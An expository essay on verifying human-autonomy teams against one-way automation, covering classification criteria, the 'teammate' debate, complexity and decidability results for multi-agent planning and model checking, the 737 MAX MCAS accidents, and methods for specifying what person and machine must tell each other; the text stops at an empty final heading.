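# Verifying human-autonomy teams compared with one-way automation: what person and machine must share about intent, status and limits

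## One-way automation and human-autonomy teams: what is being verified

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one machine that depend on each other, share a goal and each make some of the decisions. Engineers are developing such teams for fields including aviation, military operations, medicine and software development. In one-way automation, the older and more familiar arrangement, a machine performs a preset function on command while a person directs and supervises it. A lift, for example, goes to the floor whose button the passenger presses. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase, by contrast, work as a team. A machine that replaced one of them would need to do much of what that person does, including giving warning before it turned.

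Somebody has to judge whether either arrangement is fit for use before anyone relies on it. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, by proof, analysis or test. Validation means showing that the requirements are right for the real use. If a kitchen scale's specification allows an error of one gram, a technician can verify the scale by putting known weights on it. The scale would still be useless to a baker who needs two grams of yeast, and only validation would show that the specification allows too large an error for that use.

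Verifying a team includes verifying the information its partners share. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw on earlier studies of operators to argue that people in high-stakes missions need access to a system's intent, function, status and limitations before they will trust it. The machine needs the same information about the person. Intent is the goal a partner is pursuing and what it will do next, as in "I'm going to turn left at the landing" on the staircase. Status is what a partner is doing now, its mode and health, and how far the task has got, as in "I'm on the fourth step and my grip is slipping." Limits are the conditions in which a partner's performance is poor or unknown, and how uncertain it is at the moment, as in "I can't see my feet, but I think there are two steps left." Transparency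 is the degree to which one partner can learn these things about the other, and the reasoning behind them, in time to act.

### The autopilot and the wingman

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe automation as technology that gathers data, makes decisions or controls a process within a narrow task that its designers can program in advance. Such technology can be very sophisticated and even respond to the state of its user. Adaptive automation, for example, may monitor physiological signs of high workload and take over a task when a reading crosses a threshold. But people set the threshold and the response beforehand, and the machine has no authority to decide the circumstances in which it operates. Lyons and colleagues describe autonomy as technology that makes decisions independently of human control, can respond to situations it was not designed for,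 and has some authority to direct its own actions toward a goal.

Their main example compares an autopilot with an autonomous wingman, a drone that would replace the human pilot who accompanies and protects another aircraft. A pilot's life may depend on either. The autopilot makes difficult decisions about stability, yet the pilot treats it as part of the controls because its function is rigid, predictable and easy to check. To rely on the wingman, the pilot must give up control in the belief that the machine will help in trouble, without knowing beforehand how. The pilot has to wonder whether the wingman understands the threats in the same way, and whether the two can communicate enough to keep up with a changing task.

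This difference also affects verification. If a pilot selects an altitude of 10,000 feet, a verifier can check whether the aircraft holds it within tolerance. The wingman has no single correct output, because what helps depends on the threat, what the pilot is doing and what each has told the other. The number of situations to examine therefore grows quickly.

Lyons and colleagues list five essential elements of a human-autonomy team. The machine has a high level of agency, meaning the capability and authority to act. It communicates, and does so in a way that lets the person understand its intent. The two sides share mental models, which are compatible working knowledge of the equipment, the task, the division of labour and each other's strengths and weaknesses. They are also interdependent. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and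 colleagues, 2025), a paper led by NASA researchers on electric aircraft that take off vertically, defines a human-machine team in much the same way. It adds that a teammate needs more freedom to decide, and more capacity to learn, than current systems have. Usage varies, however. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), reserves "human-autonomy teaming" for machines with high autonomy and applies "human-machine teaming" to those with low to medium autonomy.

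Lyons and colleagues concede that under these definitions the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer, because machines run algorithms. Much of their review concerns what leads a person to perceive a machine as a teammate, but perception is a poor guide to what needs verifying. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, draws strong social responses and has almost no autonomy, while a warehouse cart may choose its own goals and plan where to put stock without any social relation to the people it steers around. A verifier therefore needs criteria that an engineer can apply to a design and to a record of its use.

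### Four questions for classifying a system

1. Can the machine choose its own action? What matters is whether its designers left a choice open, however hard or easy the calculation. Adaptive automation with a preset threshold and a preset response does not qualify.
2. Does each side need the other's output to do its part? A person who could complete the whole task alone, and uses the machine to do it faster or better, depends on it only weakly.
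3. Do messages change behaviour in both directions? A command always changes what a machine does. The test is whether the machine's reports also change what the person does. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which compliance with a planner's proposals to re-route a drone doubled once participants could see the reason for them.
4. Can authority move between them during operation?

A system is a human-autonomy team if the answer to all four questions is a clear yes, and one-way automation if every answer is no. Mixed answers are common. The answers are more useful than the label because each yes adds something to verify: the range of choices open to the machine, the effect of a late or missing output, the truth and timing of messages, or the handover of control.

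| | Autopilot holding a set altitude | Runway-scheduling aid that only recommends | Autonomous co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own action | No | Chooses only what to recommend | Yes |
| Each needs the other's output | The pilot relies on it; it needs only a setting | Weakly | Yes |
| Messages change behaviour both ways | Very little | Yes | Yes |
| Authority can move | Only when it switches on or off | No | Depends on the roles its designers specify |

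The scheduling aid, from a worked example by Larwood and colleagues, is the hard case. They invented the system but based the situation on a real incident in December 2023, when an air traffic controller under heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft requests an unplanned landing. The controller and the aid each assess the traffic and work out where to insert the aircraft in the landing sequence, and the controller then follows one of the two plans. Larwood and colleagues treat this as a task for a human-autonomy team.

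In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experiments and sorted them by how the members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest group, with 18 studies, an AI typically recommended and a person decided. Hughes and Habli find it difficult to explain how the AI in that group is more than a tool, since the person keeps control throughout and could do the whole task alone.

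Judged by the four questions, the aid needs part of a team analysis. Authority never passes between the controller and the aid, so there is no handover to verify. Messages still matter, because a recommendation affects what the controller considers, and the controller's decision affects what the aid observes next. The answer to the second question is also less certain than it seems, because a controller who can schedule the runway alone on a quiet morning may be unable to do so in the conditions that led to the incident, and would then need the aid.

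The co-pilot is a clearer case. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) derives the required behaviour of a system for urban air transport from crew resource management, the practices flight crews use to coordinate and cross-check each other. Neogi and colleagues describe a learning version from the same research effort. It alerted the pilot when position sensors disagreed, learned from the pilot's responses how much disagreement warranted an alert, and used what it had learned to decide when to disable a sensor that appeared faulty. The alerts are meant to change what the pilot does, and the pilot's responses change later alerts. A script stood in for the pilot in the training runs, so they did not show how real pilots would behave under this mutual influence.

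### A tool in one phase, a teammate in another

These answers apply to a phase of use, and one product can pass through several phases. When an autopilot disconnects in flight, it returns control to the pilot, who for the next few seconds needs to know its status and why it disconnected as urgently as if a colleague had let go of the controls. Lyons and colleagues describe a driverless car that exchanges control with its passenger, where the difficulty is deciding when to switch and how to make the handover safe. In one experiment that Hughes and Habli reviewed, a person in a simulated search for hostages could steer a drone or let it fly by itself.

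The same shift occurs in software development. When an assistant suggests a change, the developer reviews it and decides whether to include it. An agent may instead look up the background of a reported problem, edit several files, update the tests and propose the finished change for merging. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) says that work at this point starts to resemble collaboration. A developer can use the same product in both ways in a single afternoon. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023), where HCAI stands for "human-centred AI", treats AI systems as both tools and teammates.

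A verifier should therefore classify each phase separately and set specific requirements for the change from one phase to the next. A person who misses the change will keep supervising the machine as a tool after it has started making decisions, or keep waiting for its decisions after it has stopped making them.

### The dispute over "teammate"

Many researchers think "teammate" is an apt word when people and machines depend heavily on each other. Neogi and colleagues argue that when people do fluid, highly interdependent work toward a shared goal with a machine that appears able to act independently, adapt and learn, this can engage their tendency to cooperate socially and so make the machine a teammate rather than a tool. Lyons and colleagues see practical value in this, because a pilot who could not regard a machine wingman as a benevolent partner would continually monitor and second-guess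 it, and the cooperation would fail.

The best-known opponent of the teammate metaphor is Ben Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*. He prefers "tele-bots" for devices under human control and "supertools" for technology that makes people more capable. His main objection is about responsibility, because computers are not liable or accountable in any legal system, and he thinks they never will be. He approves of the US Air Force's change from "unmanned autonomous vehicles" to "remotely piloted vehicles", which makes clear that a pilot is responsible for what the aircraft does. He also thinks the metaphor leads to worse machines, because designers imitate people when they could exploit what computers do better. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its surroundings to the operators in text messages, although a photograph would have given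 them more information faster.

McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reports the usual reply to critics, that they confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". A search dog does not imitate a person, yet dog and handler work as a team. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) uses the same comparison to address the worry that teaming must spread responsibility around, arguing that the handler of a military AI system, like the handler of a dog, gives the orders and answers for the outcome. This seems a fair answer, but it does not show that people will understand the word "teammate" that way.

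The evidence on that question is mixed. *To LLM, or Not to LLM (2026)*, a study of how designers and developers use language models, found that treating a model as a teammate left participants unsure who owned an error, and that some delayed or avoided using capable systems when they could not establish who was accountable. They were comfortable treating a model as a teammate for brainstorming, as long as a person kept the final judgement. By contrast, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held the human member of a team more responsible when the partner was an AI. In four experiments with 1,801 participants, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating between loan applicants, and nothing showed which member had caused it. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 points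 more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when asked to imagine being that human member.

Blame, then, did not shift to the machine. But the experiments compared an AI partner with a human one, not the same AI called a "tool" and a "teammate", so they do not test Shneiderman's claim about the word. They also do not show whether the human member deserved the extra responsibility. Neogi and colleagues describe a mismatch in which one agent has the authority to act and another is responsible for the result. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other, which takes extra work and information. A verifier can check for this mismatch, whatever the machine is called, by listing each decision, who may make it, who is responsible for it, and whether the responsible person has the time and means to intervene.

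Whether a machine is called a tool or a teammate has some consequences for verification. Current airworthiness rules implicitly assume that the aircraft is the pilot's tool, and a machine with a teammate's role may not fit that assumption. Users may also expect more of a "teammate" than the design provides, so validation has to find out what they expect. The choice of word also affects how published evidence can be used. By Hughes and Habli's count, a strict definition that required unique capabilities and a machine that counts as a teammate would exclude 25 of their 54 studies (46 per cent). They doubt that findings carry over from, say, an AI that advises a decision-maker to one that shares leadership with its partner. They propose a checklist on which researchers state the members, goal, roles, interdependence, leadership and communication of the team they studied. A verifier can use it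 to judge whether a published result applies to the system at hand.

Person and machine must share much the same information whether the system is called one-way automation or a human-autonomy team. McCarthy quotes the Shneiderman side's formula for operating a supertool: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". A preview conveys intent, and managing execution requires knowing status. Shneiderman's side also wants devices that are predictable enough for a person to take responsibility for them, and that person needs to know the limits of that predictability.

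## Why cooperation makes behaviour harder to analyse, and when communication makes it easier

Larwood and colleagues argue that transparency is harder to analyse in a human-autonomy team than in conventional automation, because a team cooperates while conventional automation only takes direction. They credit this contrast to Lyons and colleagues and do not measure it. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, reach a similar judgement in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. Their concern is the state space, the set of all distinct conditions a system can be in. An autonomous machine combines so many inputs, stored data, mission circumstances and possible actions that nobody can test every combination. Sampling does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use.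 They write that the state space explodes "even faster" when the machine shares perception, reasoning or the choice of action with a person. They give no count either, so both claims rest on reasoning, not measurement.

### Five causes

A person and a machine that both make decisions run two decision loops. Larwood and colleagues divide each loop into four stages (observe, orient, decide and act) and note that the two may run at very different rates. In their runway-scheduling example, the aid may keep changing its recommendation while the controller is still trying to understand it. An analyst has to consider every order in which the stages of the two loops can occur. There are 70 possible orders if each partner goes through its four stages once, and 12,870 if each goes through them twice. When a machine waits for a command, there is only one, because the person finishes deciding before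 the machine starts.

Each partner also acts on beliefs about the other. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, although either could have passed if the other had stood still. Sparrow and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in teams, where several joint plans would succeed but the machine follows one and the person another. The fault then lies in neither partner. Even an ordinary failure becomes harder to diagnose. In one of their examples, a radar system should alert an operator to threats, but the operator keeps missing those of a certain type. The radar may fail to detect them, or the software may misclassify them, rate them as not needing an alert, or present the alert poorly. Or the operator may overlook a good alert. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs a record of how both partners reached their decisions.

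Messages take time to arrive and be read, and the world may change in the meantime. "The runway is clear" can be true when the machine sends it and false when the controller reads it. Two situations with the same aircraft in the same places may therefore lead to different outcomes if a message is still on its way in one of them.

Authority can also shift between person and machine. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two Teslas that ran into stationary fire engines at high speed while their Autopilot driving aid was on. By their account, written before the official investigations had finished, the car's radar gave so many false alarms about stationary objects that the designers had the system ignore them. The driver was responsible for avoiding stationary obstacles, but neither driver had their hands on the wheel. In such arrangements, either the person or the machine may have control, and each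 may be right or wrong about which of them has it. That makes eight combinations, and both partners are right in only two.

Finally, people adapt to the machine over time. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that Tesla drivers may become overconfident and pay less attention than the design requires. Larwood and colleagues describe what could happen if the scheduling aid repeatedly gave advice that the controller could not understand. The controller might start to ignore the advice even when it was right (disuse), or accept it without understanding it even when it was wrong (misuse). Either way, the team would behave differently after six months than it did when a verifier tested it in its first week.

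### A worked count

Some of these causes multiply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a machine has four modes and works in an environment with ten possible states. If its response to a command depends on nothing else, an analyst must consider 4 × 10 = 40 combinations.

Now suppose the machine works in a team. The person may be doing any of three tasks and may believe the machine is in any of its four modes. The machine has its own estimate of which of the three tasks the person is doing. The channel between them has five possible conditions, because it is either empty or holds one of four messages that the recipient has not yet taken in.

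| | One-way automation | Team | Team whose reports are always true and instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the environment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Machine's mode | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Person's task | – | 3 | 3 |
| Person's belief about the mode | – | 4 | – |
| Machine's estimate of the person's task | – | 3 | – |
| Message in transit | – | 5 | – |
| **Combinations** | **40** | **7,200** | **120** |

Perfect reports remove three of the factors, because the person's belief always matches the machine's mode, the machine's estimate always matches the person's task, and no message is in transit. The person's task is the only factor still added to the original 40.

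The growth in the number of states matters more than the totals, since a computer can search 7,200 states in an instant. If every number in the table doubles, the count for one-way automation rises fourfold, to 160, while the count for the team rises 64-fold, to 460,800. Behaviour also depends on how one state follows another. There are 1,600 possible pairs of successive states for the one-way machine and almost 52 million for the team. All these figures are upper limits, because some combinations can never occur, but the table leaves out shifts in authority, differing speeds and adaptation.

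### Planning for partners who see different things

Computer scientists make this difficulty precise by classifying problems according to how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. For problems in the class P, the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Problems in PSPACE need only a moderate amount of memory but, as far as anyone knows, may take exponential time. For problems in NEXP, a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, though finding one may take far longer. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

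Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman applied this classification to planning in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000). In their model, each agent receives its own observations and chooses its own actions. The agents' combined actions, along with chance, determine what happens next and what reward the team earns. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history of observations. The problem is to decide whether any set of policies would earn at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps. It is P-complete for one agent that sees the whole state, PSPACE-complete for one agent that sees only part of it, and NEXP-complete for two or more agents with different partial views. Bernstein and colleagues therefore proved that no polynomial-time method solves the team problem. They also conjecture that it takes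 doubly exponential time in the worst case.

A single agent with a partial view can summarise everything it has seen as a belief state, which gives the probability of each state of the world, and plan from that. Partners with different observations have no common belief state, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives this as the reason the complexity of planning rises from PSPACE to NEXP. Each partner must instead plan for every history of observations it might receive. With two possible observations at each of five steps, there are 32 histories. If a partner chooses between two actions after each history, there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to set its final choices, and with ten steps that number has 309 digits.

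Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a game that shows why cooperation makes behaviour harder to analyse. The environment picks two squares on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Without conferring, each agent names a tile for its square, and the team is penalised if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the squares are neighbours and the tiles do not match. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on one valid tiling of the entire grid. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only have to find two tiles that fit together.

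In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011, first published in 2002), Pynadath and Tambe added messages to the model and worked out how much they help. If sending messages carries no penalty, no policy does better than one in which every agent always reports exactly what it has observed. This is because agents that know everything the team has observed can work out what they would have done under any policy of silence or lying, and do that if it is best. The team can then plan as if it were a single agent with all the sensors.

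| What the partners can observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their combined observations reveal the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even their combined observations leave some of the state hidden | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, a paper from 2004, showed that once messages have a cost, planning is in the worst case as hard as it is without communication, even if each exchange reveals the full state. The partners have to decide when a message is worth sending, and they must also consider plans without messages, since messages may cost too much. Goldman and Zilberstein count bandwidth, the risk of revealing information to competitors and the effort of working out the message as costs. In a human-autonomy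 team, the person's attention is another obvious cost.

They also found that when every message has the same cost and the combined observations reveal the whole state, sending raw observations works as well as any other language. When costs differ, a shorter message may be better. For example, two robots trying to meet might exchange one coordinate each, or their distance from a landmark, instead of their full positions.

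Separating the work also makes planning easier. If neither partner's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other observes, and their combined observations reveal the whole state, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Goldman and Zilberstein's example is a pair of rovers that explore separately and must then meet. A designer can do the same by giving the person and the machine separate areas or tasks, but the more completely the work is divided, the less they work as a team.

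These results concern finding the best possible plan in the worst case. They do not measure how long it takes to test a particular product, and small problems may be easy. They affect verification indirectly, because designers of a large team will usually have to settle for approximate plans, so nobody can assume that the team's behaviour is the best available.

### Checking what a team can guarantee

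Verification checks whether a stated property holds. One method is model checking, which automatically searches every reachable state of a formal model for a violation. For teams, the property may be about ability, such as "the pilot and the machine can together keep the aircraft out of closed airspace, whatever the other traffic does". Researchers write such statements in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL).

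Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can answer all such questions correctly when agents have imperfect information, meaning they cannot tell some states apart, and perfect recall, meaning they can base each choice on everything they have observed so far. Their proof turns any computer program into a game with three agents, two of them teammates. Each teammate sees only one signal and must act in the same way whenever its history looks the same. The teammates can avoid an error state only by reproducing the program's steps, and they can avoid it forever if and only if the program never halts. A general method for checking teams would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no method can do that. Dima and Ţiplea attribute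 the difficulty mainly to imperfect information, because the strategies the teammates need are fairly simple.

This obstacle is stronger than NEXP-completeness because more computing time does not remove it. But it applies specifically to the question of whether a successful strategy exists. If engineers have already fixed the machine's program and written down the procedure the person will follow, they don't need to look for a strategy. They can search the resulting finite model exhaustively, which is how they prove safety properties of particular teams.

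Verification can become difficult again when the properties concern what each partner knows. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2017) reviews results for agents with perfect recall. A model checker can in principle settle whether one partner always knows something, such as the current mode, but the computation required may grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The problem becomes undecidable when properties include common knowledge, in which both partners know the mode, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A requirement that "the pilot shall know the mode" is therefore much easier to verify than one that demands common knowledge of it.

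They showed that checking becomes decidable if all actions are public, meaning that every agent observes every action. Checking can still take doubly exponential time, but the same is true when every agent sees everything. The agents may keep some information private. In battleships, for instance, players cannot see each other's boards, but everybody hears each shot and its result. Similarly, when a flight crew calls out every control input, the pilots may have looked at different instruments, but both know what each of them has done.

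The same researchers later relaxed this condition in *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (2018), which allows a limited number of hidden actions, after which all actions must be public. They suggest that this could represent an unreliable channel on which some messages fail to reach everyone. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, instead obtained decidability by requiring the agents' observations to form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything that the agent below it sees. A machine that receives all of its operator's information and more would satisfy this requirement. The hierarchy fails once the operator looks out of the window and notices something that the machine's sensors miss. Noticing such things is often the reason for having a person there. Catta,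 Ferrando and Malvone (2025), in *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Strategies*, still describe the combination of imperfect information and perfect recall as the main challenge in verifying this kind of property.

### Why people do not fit the models

The planning results apply to partners who follow policies set in advance and have exactly the same goal. Pynadath and Tambe also assume that all partners know the same model of the task and forget nothing, and that messages arrive instantly and without errors. They mention that the model could be extended to include delay, noise and the mental effort of handling messages, but their results do not cover a controller who misreads a recommendation or changes strategy after a bad experience.

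Perfect recall is an unrealistic assumption for the people in verification models. A controller handling a dozen aircraft will not remember every message from the past hour. The usual alternative, an agent that remembers nothing beyond the current state, is just as unrealistic. An action also does not become public merely because a machine displays it. If the pilot is looking elsewhere when the mode indicator changes, the change counts as private in the analysis.

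Extra messages may even make matters worse. Sparrow and colleagues warn that additional information can overload an operator and clutter a display. A person has to notice a report and judge its importance before ignoring it. In the mathematics, an agent can ignore a report without effort, so a report that carries no penalty for sending never does harm.

The theorems are still useful to a verifier because they show which assumptions the results depend on. If a safety argument relies on communication to keep the analysis manageable, it must include evidence that the reports are true, that they arrive in time and that people understand them.

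### Was one-way automation ever easy?

Conventional automation, too, has caused serious accidents because people did not understand what it was doing. The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a flight control function called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading.

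MCAS interacted with pilots in a complicated way even though it was not a teammate. Its designers had fixed both its trigger and its response, and it did not report its actions to the pilots. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but it started again a few seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor reading was still high. As a result, the crew struggled repeatedly against a function that was simple in itself.

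In its 2019 final report on the Lion Air accident, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed several gaps in what the crew could know. The flight manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS, so the pilots had no account of its intent. The alert that should have warned them when the two sensors disagreed did not work because of a development error. A different crew had controlled the same fault on the previous flight, but their log entry left out the procedure they had used. By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines how to respond to such a fault, so ignorance of MCAS explains less of that accident.

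The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's risk assessment had assumed pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced that movement, but not the false sensor reading that could cause it or the other alerts that reading would set off. The tests therefore left out much of what the pilots would have to interpret.

The objection is right about the figure of 40 in the worked count, which leaves out the person. Leaving the person out is reasonable only if the machine waits for commands and the person knows what it will do. If a function acts unprompted, the analysis also has to include what the person is doing and which mode they believe the machine is in. With the same invented numbers, this raises the count to 40 × 3 × 4 = 480.

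Even so, MCAS was easier to analyse than a human-autonomy team in some respects. It followed a fixed rule, so an engineer could calculate its response to any sensor reading and pilot input. Boeing could also correct it with a short list of fixed requirements, each of which a verifier can check. The version that the US regulator approved in 2020 compares both sensors, acts only once each time the reading becomes too high, and never moves the tail so far that the pilot cannot counter it with the control column. MCAS also had no estimate of what the crew intended, so only the crew's beliefs had to be examined. In a team, the person and the machine each act on an estimate of the other, so an error by either can lead to an error by the other.

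Cooperation therefore adds to the analysis, but how much it adds depends on what the partners share. With the invented numbers, a team whose reports were always true and instant would have 120 combinations, a quarter of the 480 for an automatic function that does not keep its operator informed.

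## Deciding what the person and the machine must tell each other

A verifier cannot test a requirement that partners "share information" until someone specifies which information, who sends it, when, and how soon it must arrive. Larwood and colleagues start from four headings (intent, function, status and limitations), which come partly from interviews with 166 US Air Force fighter pilots, published in 2018. The interviewers spoke with 131 pilots of the F-16 and 35 of the newer F-22 at eleven units. Each pilot read descriptions of two future systems and named the biggest barrier to trusting each. One system would only take over the controls briefly to prevent a mid-air collision. The other was an autonomous wingman commanded by the flight's lead pilot.

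The pilots mostly worried that the collision system would step in when they did not want it to, such as when flying close to another aircraft to check it for battle damage. Their top concern about the wingman was extra workload. They also doubted its reliability and its ability to cope with new demands, and disliked having no human decision-maker in its cockpit. The need to know a system's intent, function, status and limits was among the barriers, but it was not the main one for either system. Requirements based on these interviews should reflect this, because constant explanations from the wingman would add to the workload the pilots feared.

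No such wingman existed, so the pilots were judging a description. Holder, Huang and colleagues warn in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that asking potential users where they want help from AI has limited value unless they understand what it can do. The interviewers advised teaching pilots much of the information in advance, which would mean the machine didn't have to send it in flight. Pilots would learn how the machine sets and ranks its goals, train with it in scenarios that push it to its limits, and watch videos of its failures as well as its successes.

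The interviews therefore provide categories of information to share, but not the specific messages. Researchers have developed several methods that help identify those messages, and with each method they find some that the others tend to miss.

### Telling a partner that the goal has changed

Joint intention theory derives what teammates must tell each other from what it means to act together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers in convoy, one of whom leads until the other knows the way home. Suppose each driver intends only to play their part for as long as the other does. A leader who realises that they don't know the route could then speed off, leaving the follower puzzled, and a follower who recognises the way could pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the possibility causes trouble, because when the follower stops with a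 car fault, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

Levesque and colleagues solve this with a definition of joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they have not yet achieved it and that both want to. Mutual belief has the same endless layers as common knowledge, but what the partners believe may be false. In addition, each must keep what the paper calls a weak goal. An agent has a weak goal in any of these cases:

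- it does not believe the goal is achieved, and wants to achieve it;
- it believes the goal is achieved, and wants this to become a mutual belief;
- it believes the goal is impossible, and wants this to become a mutual belief.

The weak goals last until the partners mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that they never can, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds. An agent that privately discovers success or failure therefore stops pursuing the original goal and instead takes on the goal of letting its partner know. An agent is not allowed to give up merely because it suspects its partner has.

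This gives a requirements writer three messages that are easy to forget: "done", "can't be done" and "no longer needed". The last will often come from the person, since an aircraft searching for a missing walker, for example, cannot detect that the walker has phoned home. These messages take time and effort, but *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) argues that they let the partners share the work in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

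The theory assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief about the state of the goal, so it does not directly cover a broken radio link. To handle such cases, Levesque and colleagues suggest writing an expiry date into the reason for the commitment. An engineer could turn that into a rule that both partners treat the search as suspended after 90 seconds without contact. The theory also offers little guidance on the long period between accepting a goal and finishing with it, when the person may need to judge whether the machine is doing the task sensibly.

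### Showing the plan, the reasons and the likely outcome

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model addresses that judgement. Chen, Procci and colleagues developed it for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). They start from the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next) and ask what a machine must show so that an operator can do each of these with respect to the machine.

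| Level | What the machine shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and opportunities it took into account |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are |

An operator in a hurry may need only the machine's proposed action and its predicted outcome, not the reasons for the action. But the reasons can reveal a fault that is not obvious from the plan alone. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a machine reports that its plan allows for three constraints. The operator has intelligence reports that the machine lacks, and tells it to ignore one of the constraints. Without the explanation, the operator might never realise that a better plan was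 available.

The 2018 paper extends the model to both directions. A machine cannot find the best plan unless it understands the person's intent, constraints and overall objective, so the person must share these too. The partners are not equals, however, because the person has a "privileged loop" into the machine's decisions and can step in at any time to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a prediction.

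Holder and colleagues describe how designers applied the model to an AI assistant for computer security analysts. The designers listed the data the assistant would need, the assessments it would make and the predictions it would produce, with the uncertainty in each. They then examined how the analyst must interact with those details to reach the same three levels of understanding. In doing so, they mapped where each piece of information comes from and where it has to go.

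The model gives more help with what messages should contain than with when to send them. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, acknowledge that the experiments behind the model used static decisions, in which no trial depended on the one before. The experiments reviewed in the 2018 paper also tested only information passed from the machine to the person, so the paper leaves open how much it helps when the person shares information with the machine.

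### Showing the machine's picture of the person

A machine may also need to show what it has inferred about its human partner. In a model of transparency between people and robots, Lyons (2015) lists intent, environment, task, analytics, teamwork, human state and social intent. Environment, task and analytics cover the machine's information about its surroundings, what it is doing and how it reaches decisions. Teamwork covers its understanding of who is responsible for each part of the work, and human state covers its assessment of the person's condition, such as their workload.

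If a machine displays its assessment of what the person is doing, the person can correct mistakes. For example, if the display shows "operator: reviewing images" while the operator is talking on the radio, the operator can change the entry before the machine asks a question that nobody will answer. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and displays what it perceives the squad to be doing. They regard this as an early step towards two-way transparency. Requirements that covered only the machine's own plan and health would omit such a display.

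### Tracing who depends on whom

In coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, designers break a task into subtasks and ask who could do each one, who could help, and what each would need from the other. They express these needs as requirements for observability (a partner can see the relevant state), predictability (a partner can anticipate what the other will do) and directability (a partner can change what the other does). Holder and colleagues contrast this attention to interdependence with an approach dating from 1951, in which designers allocated each function to the person or the machine, whichever was better at it.

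Suppose a search aircraft's infrared camera picks up a warm spot on a hillside. The software cannot reliably tell a walker from a sheep, but the operator can, though only with an image. The operator therefore needs the image and a location (observability), needs to know how long the aircraft will circle before it moves on (predictability), and needs a command that makes it look again from another angle (directability). Directability is easy to leave out of a list that concentrates on what people should know, but an operator who understands that a plan is bad still needs a way to change it.

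The method also gives designers a reason to delete any message that no subtask depends on. But this works only if the task breakdown is complete, and designers cannot observe anyone using a system that does not exist yet. Holder and colleagues say that in that case practitioners have to study the closest existing work and judge which parts of it will carry over to the new system.

### What the person must tell the machine

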